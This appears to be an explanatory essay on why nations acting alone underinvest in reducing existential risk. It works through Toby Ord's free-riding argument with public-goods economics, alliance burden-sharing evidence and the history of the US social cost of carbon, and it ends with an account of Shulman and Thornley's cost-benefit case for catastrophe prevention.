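# Free-riding among nations on the reduction of existential risk, and the case for international cooperation

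## Ord's argument and the ideas it rests on

Some dangers threaten everyone now alive and everyone who might live later. Examples are a nuclear war followed by years of failed harvests, an engineered pandemic, or a powerful technology that its makers cannot control. A country that works to reduce such a danger protects people everywhere, but its own taxpayers pay for the work. Several philosophers and economists have therefore concluded that countries deciding separately will spend too little on protection and run too many risks, and that they could do better together. The best-known version of this argument is in *The Precipice* (2020), a book on the risks to humanity's future by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord. Nearly all of the argument comes from ordinary public economics, the branch of economics that deals with clean air and national defence.

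### The terms

Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, and an existential risk as a risk of such a catastrophe. Extinction is the clearest case. Humanity could also lose its potential while people remain alive, through a collapse of civilisation from which the survivors can never rebuild or a worldwide tyranny that nobody can ever overthrow. Ord compares humanity's potential to a child's. An accident or a missed education can rule out most of what she could have done with her life, so her parents guard against both. The loss must be permanent. The Black Death killed between a fifth and a half of Europe's people, but it falls outside the definition because European civilisation survived. A threat to a single country is also excluded, even if it would ruin that country completely.

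A public good is one that its supplier cannot keep anyone from enjoying, and that one person can enjoy without leaving less for others. Ord's example is clean air. *The economics of air pollution from fossil fuels* (Newbery, 2017) uses the same example and notes that whoever provides clean air for one person provides it for all. Sellers therefore cannot charge for it, and a free market supplies too little. Similarly, a shipowner who refuses to contribute to a lighthouse's upkeep can still steer by its light. Economists call it free-riding when someone enjoys a good that others pay for without paying their own share.

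Some public goods benefit people across countries or generations. The ozone layer shields people in every country from ultraviolet light, which makes it a global public good. When a town council plants oaks along a public road, the shade will mostly benefit people not yet born, which makes it an intergenerational public good.

An externality is a harm or benefit that falls on someone other than the person who decides. Smoke from a garden bonfire that spoils a neighbour's washing is a negative externality, and a lighthouse beam that guides ships whose owners never paid for it is a positive one. When many parties ignore their externalities, the result is often a collective-action problem, in which everyone does what is best for themselves and all end up worse off than if they had cooperated. For example, if one spectator at a football match stands to see better, the row behind has to stand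 too, and soon the whole crowd is standing, which is more tiring than sitting and gives them the same view as before.

### The argument in four steps

Ord makes the argument in the second chapter of *The Precipice*, as part of his explanation of why the world neglects existential risk despite its importance.

1. Protection from existential risk is a public good. It benefits everyone, and one person's safety takes nothing from another's. Markets will therefore supply too little of it.
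2. Within a country, the usual cure for that failure is a government that raises taxes and pays for the good. But the people who benefit from this good live all over the world. A government that acts alone bears the full cost while its citizens receive a small part of the benefit, so it does too little and hopes to free-ride on the efforts of others.
3. The same reasoning applies to causing harm. When a government adopts a policy that adds to existential risk, its own people bear only a small part of the expected loss. Nations therefore create too much risk as well as too little protection.
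4. The beneficiaries include future people. Even if every nation now existing acted as one, they would be weighing the interests of a single generation, and they would still undervalue protection.

The second step of Ord's argument assumes that governments are well informed and act in the long-term interest of their citizens. They still undervalue protection, because they count only the benefit to their own people. Real governments are also short-sighted. Ord observes that politicians and officials focus on the cycle of elections and news, and that a benefit so widely dispersed has no natural constituency to fight for it. He adds that if small groups or individuals ever gain the power to cause an existential catastrophe, they will bear a far smaller share of the loss than any nation would. He also notes that because no effective world body manages these risks, the world reacts slowly and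 a single hostile country is more likely to derail a common effort.

Protection against existential risk fits the definition of a public good very well in most cases. This is partly due to how existential risk is defined, since an event that spared one country's future would hardly have destroyed humanity's potential. There are exceptions. A commenter in *X-risks are a tragedies of the commons*, a discussion thread on GreaterWrong, points out that taxpayers might fund shelters meant to help a chosen few survive a catastrophe. The shelters could save the species but do nothing for most of the people who paid for them.

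Participants in the same thread disagree about whether "tragedy of the commons", the phrase Ord applied to nations in the Future of Life Institute's podcast episode *The Precipice* (2020), is the right name for the problem. The phrase properly describes a shared pasture, where each cow leaves less grass for the others and the remedy is an owner who limits grazing. One participant objects that protection is instead like a lighthouse, which no ship uses up, and that the difficulty is the lack of a price to guide how much to build. Another replies that if the world can tolerate only so much danger in total, risky behaviour is the scarce resource, and each country's gamble leaves less room for the rest. Each describes a different part of Ord's argument. The second step is a lighthouse problem and calls for contributions, such as an agreement to fund vaccine research. The third is closer to a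 pasture problem and calls for restraint, such as an agreement not to build a certain kind of weapon. There is no reason to expect these two kinds of agreement to be equally easy to reach or to police.

Unlike the others, the fourth step rests on a contested ethical claim. Some philosophers hold that an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody who exists, and on a strict version of that view, nobody wrongs people who never come to exist. An economist's discount rate can have a similar effect. At 5% a year, Ord notes, the entire future is worth only about twenty times the coming year. Ord rejects applying such a rate to human wellbeing because it would treat one person's headache a million years from now as mattering more than the agony of a billion people a million years later. A reader who is unpersuaded can still accept the first three steps, which depend only on the interests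 of people alive today.

### The factors of undervaluation

Ord illustrates the second step with population figures. The United Kingdom has about 70 million people, a little under 1% of the world's population. If it acted alone, it would bear all of the cost for about a hundredth of the benefit, so its government would value the work at about a hundredth of its true worth. The fraction is one fiftieth for Russia, one twentieth for the United States, and one fifth for China.

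These figures are the world's population divided by each country's, rounded. Readers can repeat the calculation with approximate populations for 2026, taking the world's as 8.3 billion.

| Country | Population (approx.) | Share of world | Factor, recomputed | Ord's factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 70 million | 0.8% | 119 | 100 |
| Russia | 144 million | 1.7% | 58 | 50 |
| United States | 345 million | 4.2% | 24 | 20 |
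| China | 1.41 billion | 17% | 5.9 | 5 |
| India | 1.47 billion | 18% | 5.6 | not given |
| Australia | 28 million | 0.3% | 296 | not given |

Ord's four figures are sound, and all are slightly conservative. China and India have about twenty times as much reason as the United Kingdom to act alone, and about fifty times as much as Australia. The United States, China, India and the European Union (some 450 million people) together hold about 44% of the world's population, so a government that represented all of them would undervalue protection by a factor of only 2.3. Cooperation among a few large powers would therefore remove most of the undervaluation described in the second step.

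The factors measure how much a government undervalues protection. How far its spending falls short also depends on how quickly each extra pound or dollar buys less safety. Ord bases the factors on population, which is reasonable for extinction if a government thinks of the loss as a number of lives. If they were based on economic output instead, the United States, which produces roughly a quarter of the world's output, would have a factor of about 4, a fifth or a sixth of its factor based on population. Poorer countries with large populations would have higher factors than the table gives them. The factors also assume that citizens care nothing for foreigners, and any concern they do have would lower the factors.

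### Where the idea came from

Ord did not originate the argument. The philosopher Nick Bostrom stated the core of it in 2002, in the paper *Existential Risks*. In a passage quoted by a commenter in *X-risks are a tragedies of the commons*, Bostrom calls reductions in existential risk global public goods, which the market may therefore undersupply. Bostrom adds that dealing with these risks may take international action, and that a state's sovereignty is not "a legitimate excuse" for leaving a major existential risk unchecked. That last claim is about what nations ought to do and doesn't explain why they would do it.

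Bostrom and Ord were among the seven contributors to the Future of Humanity Institute's policy brief *Unprecedented Technological Risks* (2014). According to the brief, even a large country can capture only a small proportion of the value of work to reduce these risks. It also argues that new risks are especially hard for a group of nations to deal with, because the nations must first agree on how serious the danger is. In an ordinary market, a few speculators who take an unfamiliar danger seriously can move prices, whatever everyone else believes, but a global public good has no such price. Regulation is also difficult because its costs fall on a few regulators and industries, which have strong reason to lobby, while its benefits are thinly spread and, when safety measures work, largely invisible.

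The brief also gives a rough estimate of the expected loss from catastrophe. World output was then about $70 trillion a year. At a discount rate of 3%, and with no growth, all future output has a present value of more than $2,000 trillion. The brief assumes a 10% chance of catastrophe over the century, or 0.1% a year, and assumes that the catastrophe would destroy a tenth of the value of civilisation. The expected loss is therefore at least $200 billion a year. Ord's factors reduce this to $2 billion for the United Kingdom and $10 billion for the United States, though the American figure would be nearer $50 billion if based on share of output. The 10% comes from a poll of participants at a 2008 conference in Oxford and deserves little weight as a measurement, but the method of dividing the loss between countries does not depend on the total.

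Three years later the Global Priorities Project, a research group in Oxford, took the argument to diplomats in *Existential Risk* (2017), a report funded by the Finnish foreign ministry. The report describes the neglect of future people as "temporal free riding": the present generation enjoys the benefits of inaction and leaves its successors to suffer the consequences. It also explains why free-riding is harder to stop between nations than within them. A state can compel its citizens to pay for defence or education, but under international law an agreement binds only the states that consent to it, so a country may decline to join. The group's counterexample is the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that came into force in 1989 to protect the ozone layer. Nearly every state ratified it, although it had no central enforcement body and many of its benefits go to people not yet born. The treaty shows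 that nations can supply a global public good, but the group concedes that many existential risks may be much harder to resolve.

Andrew Leigh, an economist and minister in the Australian government, made Ord's argument the subject of the Giblin Lecture at the University of Tasmania on 21 May 2026. The lecture appears on the government's website as the Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026). Leigh cites Ord and calls human extinction "the ultimate market failure", since most of the people with a stake in preventing it do not yet exist and so cannot vote, buy insurance or sue.

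Leigh also restates the problem in symbols. Let M be the effort that a society puts into reducing the risk, A its stock of dangerous capability and D its stock of defences. The probability of extinction, p, rises with A and falls with D, so effort can work by two routes:

dp/dM = (∂p/∂A)(∂A/∂M) + (∂p/∂D)(∂D/∂M)

The first product is the effect of restraining dangerous capability, and the second is the effect of building defences. Both are negative, meaning that they make extinction less likely. But whoever supplies the effort receives only part of the benefit. Leigh attributes this to the two causes in Ord's account, the spread of beneficiaries across countries and across generations, and to a third that Ord's four steps do not separate out. A company or country that raises A gains profit or strategic advantage for itself, while one that raises D confers much of the gain on its rivals. Innovation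 therefore tilts towards capability even when nobody intends harm. Leigh's two main examples are advanced AI and biotechnology. The logic is that of Ord's third step, but Leigh makes the motive explicit, which is the large private gain from taking risks.

### What Ord thought could be done

In the Future of Life Institute's April 2020 interview, Lucas Perry asked Ord whether humanity could slow the growth of its technological power or would have to focus on becoming wiser. Ord answered that this would not be very hard if it were a "single player game". A unified humanity could develop its powers more carefully and invest heavily in institutions and in thinking things through. But the world has many players, and if one country holds back, others may run ahead and produce a similar amount of risk.

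Ord therefore thought it extremely difficult for humanity to go slow on technology, and recommended against trying. Few people were then working to protect the long-term future, and Ord thought that arguing against technological progress would be "a really poor use of their energies" and would probably alienate the people they hoped to persuade. He recommended improving humanity's collective wisdom instead, for example by building institutions that overcome tragedies of the commons between nations.

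These are two separate reasons. The remark about scarce advocates describes the situation in 2020 and loses force as their number grows. The remark about other countries running ahead describes a structural problem, but it is hard to reconcile with Ord's remedy. A race in which nobody dares to slow down alone is itself one of the international commons problems that Ord wants institutions to overcome. Such institutions are valuable because they let nations make sacrifices together that none would make alone, and slower development is one such sacrifice. A coordinated slowdown is therefore possible in principle if the institutions can work, and if they cannot, the case for relying on them is weak for other risks too. The interview supports the narrower point that it is futile for one country to slow down by itself where others can quickly take its place.

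### Two questions

Ord gives striking evidence that nations neglect existential risk, but it is hard to tell whether free-riding is the cause. In 2020 the body responsible for the international ban on biological weapons had a yearly budget of $1.4 million, less than that of an average McDonald's restaurant. Free-riding is only one possible explanation for such low spending. Ord also suspects that most people do not yet believe in the threats. The Global Priorities Project adds that people respond poorly to scale, citing a study in which they offered $80 to save 2,000 birds from drowning in oil ponds and $88 to save 200,000. A government that does not believe in a danger, or cannot grasp its scale, will neglect it even if its own citizens would receive the whole benefit of prevention. To show that free-riding is responsible, one would have to know how much protection a country would buy for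 its own sake alone, and whether it already buys less than that.

It is also unclear whether agreements would solve the problem. Each nation has the same reason to stay out of a treaty, or to cheat on it, as it had to neglect the risk, so signing one does not by itself change its incentives. Nor does any treaty among present governments represent future generations. An agreement that worked perfectly could make Britain's government value protection a hundred times as much, but by Ord's fourth step that would still be too little.

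## Why a nation acting alone spends too little on reducing risk

Suppose governments can buy safety in small units, such as one more laboratory to monitor for new diseases. If governments fund the best projects first, each additional unit does less good than the one before. The world should keep buying until the next unit's total benefit to people everywhere would only equal its cost. A nation that considers only its own people will stop sooner, because it weighs the same cost against a fraction of the benefit.

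Everyone enjoys the same unit of a public good at once, so its benefits have to be added together. If MB₁ is the benefit of the next unit to nation 1, MB₂ the benefit to nation 2 and so on, and MC is the cost of that unit, the right amount for the world satisfies

MB₁ + MB₂ + … + MBₙ = MC

A nation acting alone increases its spending on reducing existential risk until the marginal benefit to itself equals the marginal cost. This is too little, because the spending also benefits other nations. At the efficient level, the sum of the marginal benefits to all nations equals the marginal cost. Economists call this the Samuelson condition, after Paul Samuelson, who set out the mathematics in *The Pure Theory of Public Expenditure* in 1954 and credited Italian, Austrian and Scandinavian writers with the underlying theory.

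### A worked example

If ten equal nations spend a total of S on protection, and the benefit to the world is 20√S in the same units of money, each nation receives a tenth of that benefit, or 2√S.

The next unit of spending is worth 10/√S to the world and costs 1, so the world should spend 100. The benefit is then 200 and the net gain is 100. Each nation pays 10 and receives 20.

One nation gains only 1/√S from the next unit of spending, where S is total spending. That equals the unit's cost when S is 1, so nations that choose separately will spend 1 between them. The world's benefit is then 20 and its net gain is 19. This is 81% less than the nations could have gained, even though each made the best choice for itself.

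Each nation would rather cooperate, for a net gain of 10, than act alone, for a net gain of 1.9. But each would do even better if it let the others pay. If nine nations pay 10 each and the tenth pays nothing, total spending falls from 100 to 90 and the tenth nation's benefit falls from 20 to about 19. It loses about 1 in benefit but saves 10, and the other nine have the same incentive not to pay.

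### From undervaluation to underspending

In this example, each nation undervalues protection by a factor of 10, but spending falls by a factor of 100. The size of the gap depends on how fast returns diminish. Here the benefit grows with the square root of spending, so returns diminish slowly, and spending must quadruple to halve the value of the next unit. A nation that receives a tenth of the benefit stops spending when the next unit would still give the world ten times what it costs, which happens at a hundredth of the ideal spending.

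Now suppose the world's benefit from total spending S is 100 times the natural logarithm of S. The next unit of spending is then worth 100/S to the world and 10/S to each nation. Total spending is 100 if nations cooperate and 10 if each chooses separately. Spending is therefore too low by a factor of ten, the same factor by which each nation undervalues the benefit. If returns diminish faster than this, spending is too low by a smaller factor.

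If the value of the next unit of spending is proportional to 1/Sᵃ, where S is total spending, a nation that undervalues protection by a factor F will spend 1/F^(1/a) of the ideal amount. The table applies this to three of Ord's factors, assuming nobody else contributes.

| Nation and Ord's factor | Slow (a = ½, square root) | Medium (a = 1, logarithm) | Fast (a = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, 5 | 4% of ideal spending | 20% | 45% |
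| United States, 20 | 0.25% | 5% | 22% |
| United Kingdom, 100 | 0.01% | 1% | 10% |

A factor of 100 could mean that Britain would buy a tenth of the right amount or a ten-thousandth of it, depending on how quickly returns diminish, which is very hard to know for existential risk.

If the returns on spending do not diminish, a nation may give nothing. *The power and challenges of cooperation*, an essay on climate policy, illustrates this with a game. Ten players have €100 each and may put any amount into a pot, which is doubled and divided equally among them. A player who puts in €100 gets only €20 back, so each player is better off keeping the money whatever the others do, even though they would all finish with €200 if everyone put in everything.

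Real nations are also unequal, and this changes who pays. If one nation in the square-root example receives 25% of the benefit and fifteen others receive 5% each, the large nation's benefit is 5√S, so it wants total spending of 6.25. At that level, the next unit of spending is worth only 0.2 to a small nation but costs 1, so the large nation supplies all 6.25. Its net gain is 6.25, while the others together receive benefits of 37.5 without paying anything.

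This looks unfair, but the world is better off than when ten equal nations chose separately. Its net gain is 43.75, compared with 19. A nation with a large stake has more reason to act, and everyone else benefits from its size. (The example assumes that safety depends on the simple total of everyone's effort, which is not true of every kind of protection.)

### Why large allies pay more

Economists worked out this pattern for military alliances long before anyone applied it to existential risk. Mancur Olson and Richard Zeckhauser spent the summer of 1965 at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. Zeckhauser recalls in *Mancur Olson and the Tragedy of the Unbalanced Commons* that they were puzzled there by why the United States was contributing far more than its share to NATO, the Western military alliance, when the Soviet Union threatened America's allies more than America itself.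 *An Economic Theory of Alliances* (Olson and Zeckhauser, 1966) offered an explanation that did not depend on American virtue or European irresponsibility, which some observers had cited.

They imagined two allies, Big Atlantis and Little Atlantis, which face the same costs and a common enemy. Forces that deter the enemy protect both countries, so each benefits from the other's spending. Big Atlantis values defence more, so it would buy more than Little Atlantis if each were alone. Once it has bought that amount, Little Atlantis already has more defence than it would have bought for itself, so it buys none.

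That extreme result leaves out the effect of income. When an ally provides free defence, a country has more money to spend on everything, and it may spend some of it on more defence. Little Atlantis may then contribute something, but still less than its share. Suppose Big Atlantis is twice as large and contributes twice as much. Both enjoy the same total defence, but another unit protects twice as many people in Big Atlantis and costs the same whoever buys it, so either Big Atlantis will want to buy more or Little Atlantis will want to buy less.

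Olson and Zeckhauser therefore expected larger NATO members to spend a larger percentage of their income on defence. In 1964 the United States spent 9.0% of its national product, Britain 7.0%, Belgium 3.7%, Denmark 3.3% and Luxembourg 1.7%. Across fourteen members, the rank correlation between the size of the economy and the percentage spent on defence was 0.49, which was statistically significant at the 5% level. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two rankings matched exactly, and 0 that they were unrelated. Figures for 1960 gave a correlation of 0.635, and differences in income per person did not explain the pattern.

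The evidence is weaker than it appears, because two countries strongly affect the correlation. Portugal had the second-smallest economy on the list but spent 7.7%, partly to fight an independence movement in Angola. Excluding Portugal raises the 1964 correlation to 0.73, while excluding the United States lowers it to 0.36, which is not significant for thirteen countries. Measurement is also a problem, since much American spending served purposes outside Europe.

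Olson and Zeckhauser looked for the same pattern in United Nations contributions and foreign aid. Among 97 UN members in 1961, those with larger economies tended to pay more relative to their assessed contributions, with a correlation of 0.40. For foreign aid in 1960, the correlation between a donor's national income and the percentage it gave was 0.77. In 1962 it was only 0.44 across twelve donors, just short of statistical significance, and Olson and Zeckhauser reserved judgement.

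Their most interesting test concerned NATO's shared pipelines and supply depots. A country paid the whole cost of anything it added to its main forces, but members split infrastructure costs by negotiated percentages, so each paid a fixed share of any addition. The theory implies that larger members should then no longer pay a disproportionate share. In fact, smaller members spent a larger percentage of their income on infrastructure, with a correlation of −0.54 between national income and the percentage spent. Cost-sharing was probably not the only reason, since the facilities were in continental Europe, where many of the smaller members also gained foreign earnings and eventual ownership.

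The ten-nation example shows why sharing the cost works. If each nation pays a tenth of every unit, the next unit costs it 0.1 instead of 1. Its own benefit from that unit is 1/√S, which equals 0.1 when S is 100. Each nation therefore wants S to be 100, the best amount for the world, even though it still considers only its own interests. A similar rule works in the game with the doubling pot. Each player names a sum, and everyone pays the lowest sum named. A player who raises that minimum by €1 makes all ten pay €1 more and gets €2 back. Countries must first agree to be bound by such a rule.

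#### When allies pay more than the theory implies

Portugal's army in Angola also illustrates a general exception. A country will pay for forces that serve a purely national purpose whatever its allies do, and these forces may strengthen the alliance as a by-product. Olson and Zeckhauser concluded that allies who distrust one another may therefore provide more for their common defence than allies in perfect harmony. They also made an exception for all-out war, when a country may put everything it can into defence. Britain, for example, did not cut back its war effort as American forces grew between 1941 and 1944.

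Later research gave more weight to these national benefits. In a 2001 survey of work on alliances, the economists Todd Sandler and Keith Hartley wrote that the link between a NATO member's size and its defense burden weakened after the 1960s. They connected the change to a strategy that relied more on conventional forces, which protect the country that has them more than its allies. The original theory fits best when the benefits reach everyone.

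Nations acting alone will neglect some kinds of protection against existential risk more than others. A disease laboratory helps its own country with ordinary outbreaks every year, so a government has reason to pay for it even if nobody ever engineers a pandemic. Research into how to feed the world after a nuclear winter has few such side benefits. Cornes and Itaya (2004), in *Models with Two or More Public Goods*, found that when contributors choose separately, they typically provide the wrong mix of public goods as well as too little of them. Nations acting alone might therefore spend too little on safety and direct that spending at the wrong dangers.

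### When one country gives more, others may give less

When nations spend too little on reducing existential risk, a generous one can spend more, but the others will notice and may then spend less.

In the square-root example with one large nation, that nation wants total spending of 6.25 and doesn't care who provides it. If the small nations spend 3 out of conscience, the large one will cut its own spending by the same amount, to 3.25. This saves the large nation money but makes the world no safer. The small nations can increase safety only if they spend more than 6.25 between them.

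When income affects how much protection a nation wants, other nations usually offset only part of an increase in one nation's spending. Suppose two nations have incomes of 90 each, and each counts the other's safety spending as part of its own resources. Each wants total safety spending to equal half of those resources. In equilibrium both spend 30, for a total of 60. If the first nation commits to spending 40, the second has resources of 130 and wants total safety spending of 65, so it cuts its contribution from 30 to 25, offsetting half of the first nation's increase.

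More surprisingly, transferring 10 of income from the first nation to the second changes only how they divide the safety spending. The two nations now have incomes of 80 and 100. The first cuts its safety spending to 20 and the second raises its own to 40. Total safety spending is still 60, and each nation still has 60 left for everything else.

This is an example of the neutrality theorem, which the economist Peter Warr proved in 1983 and which Theodore Bergstrom, Lawrence Blume and Hal Varian extended in 1986. Faias, Moreno-García and Myles (2020), in *Bergstrom, Blume, and Varian*, give a short proof. Let wᵢ be a contributor's income, G total provision and G₋ᵢ what everyone else provides. Someone who wants more of the good as their resources grow will choose a total G that rises with wᵢ + G₋ᵢ. The relationship can be turned round:

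wᵢ + G₋ᵢ = fᵢ(G)

Add up this equation over all contributors, of whom there are k. Each contributor's gift appears in everyone else's equation, so the sum is

(total income of contributors) + (k − 1)G = f₁(G) + f₂(G) + … + fₖ(G)

The incomes enter only through their total. Moving money from one contributor to another leaves the total unchanged, so it also leaves G unchanged.

The theorem holds only if the money moves between parties who already contribute and nobody loses more than they were contributing. *Voluntary Contributions to a Public Good* adds that neutrality can fail even among identical countries if they consider how their contributions change the relative prices of private goods. Barbieri and Malueg studied contributors with private information and found that when one gives more, the others can cut their contributions by less than the increase, by the same amount, or by more.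 Full offsetting is therefore a possibility to check for in each case rather than a law.

The exceptions also suggest a remedy. Faias and colleagues report a result by Richard Cornes and Todd Sandler in which three parties value a public good but only one pays for it. If each of the other two gives the payer $1, the payer has $2 more and will spend some of it on the good. If that extra provision is worth more than $1 to each donor, all three are better off. The gain is easier to achieve when there are more non-contributors, but they have to act together, since a single $1 gift might not be worth making. Small countries that would add nothing useful on their own could therefore help by jointly paying a large country to do more.

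Nations can also offer each other matching grants. A nation that promises to add 50 cents to every dollar another spends on safety lowers the other's price of safety. This is much more effective than an unconditional gift, which reduces the other's need to buy any. According to Faias and colleagues, small matching grants always make everyone better off if all parties are contributors.

### How large is a nation's share?

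All these results depend on the fraction of the world's benefit that goes to one country. Ord's factors base that fraction on population and leave out any concern for foreigners. Governments and economists often measure benefits by what people are willing to pay, which depends heavily on income.

The next table shows how much each country's factor changes when it is based on output instead of population. The output shares are approximate and use market exchange rates. The last column uses population but assumes that citizens value a benefit to a foreigner one tenth as much as the same benefit to a compatriot.

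| Country | Factor by population | Share of world output | Factor by output | Factor by population, with some concern for foreigners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 119 | 3.4% | 30 | 9 |
| Russia | 58 | 2% | 50 | 9 |
| United States | 24 | 26% | 4 | 7 |
| China | 5.9 | 17% | 6 | 4 |
| India | 5.6 | 3.6% | 28 | 4 |
| Australia | 296 | 1.6% | 60 | 10 |

Measured by output, the United States has the most reason to act alone, and India drops from first place to near Britain's position. China's factor barely changes. Predictions of who will pay therefore depend heavily on the measure used.

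The American factor falls from 24 to 4 because the second column places a lower value on the rest of the world. The amount that Americans would pay to protect themselves is the same in both columns. Counting by population treats an Indian's life as worth as much as an American's, so the world's total loss is 24 times the American loss, whereas counting by willingness to pay gives less weight to people who have less money, so the total is only four times the American loss. The Center on Global Energy Policy's *The Social Cost of Carbon Is Gone* describes the philosopher Paul Kelleher's objection to using willingness to pay in climate policy, which is that adding up what each person would pay systematically undervalues those with fewer resources.

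If all lives count equally, Ord's factors, which are based on population, are the better guide to how far a nation's conduct falls short of what would be right. A negotiator would also need factors based on income, which are the better guide to what nations would actually agree to fund, since poor countries have less money to contribute.

Concern for foreigners has an even larger effect on small countries. If s is a nation's share and its citizens give a foreigner's benefit a weight of c, the factor becomes

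1 / (s + c(1 − s))

With c at one tenth, Britain's factor falls from 119 to 9. No nation's factor can exceed 1/c, because even a country with almost no people would count a fraction c of the world's benefit. With c at only one hundredth, Britain's factor still falls to 55. So Ord's figure of 100 for Britain holds only if Britain is almost completely indifferent to foreigners. The figures for larger countries depend much less on this assumption.

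This does not eliminate the problem. In the example with ten equal nations and a square-root benefit, a weight of one tenth raises each nation's effective share from 10% to 19%. Total spending rises from 1 to 3.6, but the ideal is 100. It is also unclear whether governments act on their citizens' concern, especially when the people who would benefit cannot vote.

### Counting foreign harm: the social cost of carbon

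American climate policy shows what happens when a government stops counting harm abroad. The social cost of carbon is an estimate, in money, of the damage from emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide. Since 2008, federal agencies have used such estimates to judge whether regulations are worth their cost. Carbon dioxide spreads throughout the atmosphere, so most of the damage from a tonne emitted in the United States falls on other countries. Some administrations have counted all of this damage, while others have counted only the part that falls on the United States.

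Congressional Research Service's *Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2025) gives most of the history, which the table continues to the present.

| Administration | Whose harm counts | Estimate per tonne | Discount rate | Dollars of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obama, 2010 | Global | $50 for emissions in 2030 | 2.5% | 2007 |
| Trump, 2019 rule | Domestic | $1 to $8 | 7% to 3% | 2016 |
| Biden, 2021 | Global | $89 for emissions in 2030 | 2.5% | 2020 |
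| Biden, 2023 | Global | $140 to $380 for emissions in 2030 | 2.5% to 1.5% | 2020 |
| Trump, from 2025 | Domestic, where the law requires an analysis | No uniform estimate | – | – |

Excluding harm to foreigners explains only part of the difference between $50 and $1, because the discount rate also changed. The 2019 estimates all counted only domestic harm, yet lowering the rate from 7% to 3% raised the figure from $1 to $8. Columbia University's Center on Global Energy Policy likewise attributes the fall in the estimate for 2020 emissions, from $45 under Obama to between $1 and $6 under Trump, to two disagreements, only one of which was about whose harm to count.

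Ted Gayer, an economist at the Brookings Institution, gave a cleaner comparison in testimony quoted in Reason's *The Social Cost of Carbon Calculation Debate*, putting the global measure at 4 to 14 times the domestic one. The low end matches the American factor based on output (about 4), and the high end is well below the factor based on population (24). So Ord's factor of 20 for the United States is somewhat too high for climate change. Extinction might be different, because it would kill everyone in every country, whereas climate damage varies from place to place.

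Gayer's testimony also shows that the choice between counting global and domestic benefits can decide a policy. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) calculated that the Clean Power Plan, Obama's rule to cut emissions from power stations, would bring global climate benefits of $30 billion in 2030 at a cost of $7.3 billion. The domestic climate benefits were only $2 billion to $7 billion. On climate grounds alone, a government that counted only the benefits to its own people would have rejected the rule, even though its global benefits were about four times its cost. Gayer considered this a reason to use the domestic figure, since Americans would pay for the rule.

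#### The argument over which figure to use

According to the Congressional Research Service, supporters of the global figure argue from self-interest that damage abroad can affect Americans, and that American emissions cuts may encourage other countries to make their own, which would benefit the United States. The second argument relies on reciprocity, which the model leaves out because it treats each nation's choice as separate. If other nations respond to one nation's spending by doing more themselves, that spending reduces risk by more than its direct effect.

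Critics doubt that other countries will reciprocate fully. An opinion article in The Hill also argues that American law, including the Clean Air Act, directs regulators to consider benefits to the nation. A student commentary from Temple Law School points out that economics cannot settle the dispute, because cost-benefit analysis does not determine whose welfare should count.

American officials used the global figure for years, which is evidence against the simplest version of Ord's argument, because it shows that governments sometimes count harm to foreigners in full. But the first Trump administration abandoned the practice in 2017, the Biden administration restored it in 2021, and the second Trump administration abandoned it again in 2025. A policy that can change with each presidential election is a weak basis for protection that has to last for generations.

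#### The position in 2026

The present policy dates from January 2025, when Donald Trump ordered agencies to drop the Biden-era estimates of the social cost of carbon. The best known of these was $190 a tonne (Chemnick, 2025, *White House bars agencies from using social cost of carbon*). That May, the White House official Jeffrey Clark told agencies they would need to put a money value on emissions in "few to none" of their decisions. *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154* (Clark, 2025) added that any analysis should cover only domestic effects unless the law required more.

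In February 2026 the EPA withdrew its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare, and repealed the vehicle emissions standards that rested on it. According to *Eliminating the Foundation* (2026), by Harvard's Environmental & Energy Law Program, the EPA argued that the relevant law covers harm from local or regional exposure but not global exposure, and that emissions from new American vehicles do not cause the danger on their own. In September the agency also repealed the 2024 carbon standards for power plants and proposed to find that it had no authority to regulate climate pollution from those plants, according to Hankins, Doniger and Levin (2026), in *The EPA Cooks the Books in Trying to Cook the Planet*. They work for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group that is suing the agency over the repeal.

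When the EPA weighed the costs and benefits of repealing the vehicle standards, it assigned no cost to the extra emissions. According to Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding*, the EPA reasoned that the resulting rise in global temperature would be smaller than the uncertainty in the estimates. The research institute replies that many small changes add up to a large one, and that analysts should account for uncertainty instead of leaving the effect out. It estimates from its own modelling that repealing the standards for cars and light trucks would cost $700 billion or more by 2050, while the EPA had claimed that repealing the vehicle standards would bring gains of up to $1 trillion. The figures differ partly because the two sides count fuel savings differently.

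A government can drop the estimate and still take the harm into account. In the Center on Global Energy Policy article that discusses Kelleher's objection, an economist who worked on the Biden administration's estimate argues that a future American government might do better without one, because analysts can get almost any figure by changing a few reasonable assumptions. Britain stopped basing its appraisals on the social cost of carbon in 2009 and now values emissions cuts by the cost of meeting its climate targets. The European Union regulates emissions strictly without putting a price on the damage. Britain receives a very small part of the benefit from its own cuts, so narrow self-interest alone can't easily explain its legally binding targets.

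American policy departs from narrow self-interest in the opposite direction. If Gayer's range is right, a free-riding United States would count between a fourteenth and a quarter of the damage from its emissions. In its analysis of the vehicle repeal, the EPA counted none of it, not even the harm to Americans.

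## How much national self-interest alone would justify

Free-riding explains why a nation does less to reduce existential risk than would be best for the world. But if a country spends much less than even its own people's interests warrant, and no other country has done the work in its place, something besides free-riding is part of the cause.

### The case for the United States

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* (2025), argue that the United States spends far less on preventing catastrophes than its own interests justify. They use the cost-benefit analysis that American agencies already apply to road safety and pollution rules, and they count only the benefits to Americans.

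They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. This includes catastrophes that are not existential, since the survivors might recover. For the next hundred years they use Ord's estimates: a 10% risk from AI, 3% from engineered pandemics, and 5% for a full-scale nuclear war, which they assume would kill five billion people, mostly through famine. If these dangers are independent, the chance of avoiding all of them is 0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95, or about 83%. That leaves a 17% risk over the century, or 1.85% a decade if spread evenly. The average American would then have about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

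Shulman and Thornley then price a package of measures for the decade. It includes the Biden administration's 2023 plan for biological threats, extended from five years to ten ($176 billion), a network to monitor waterways and sewage for new pathogens ($122 billion), and up to $10 billion each for reducing nuclear risk and for AI safety. The total is about $320 billion, which they round up to $400 billion. They judge that the package would cut the risk of global catastrophe over the decade by at least 0.1 percentage points.

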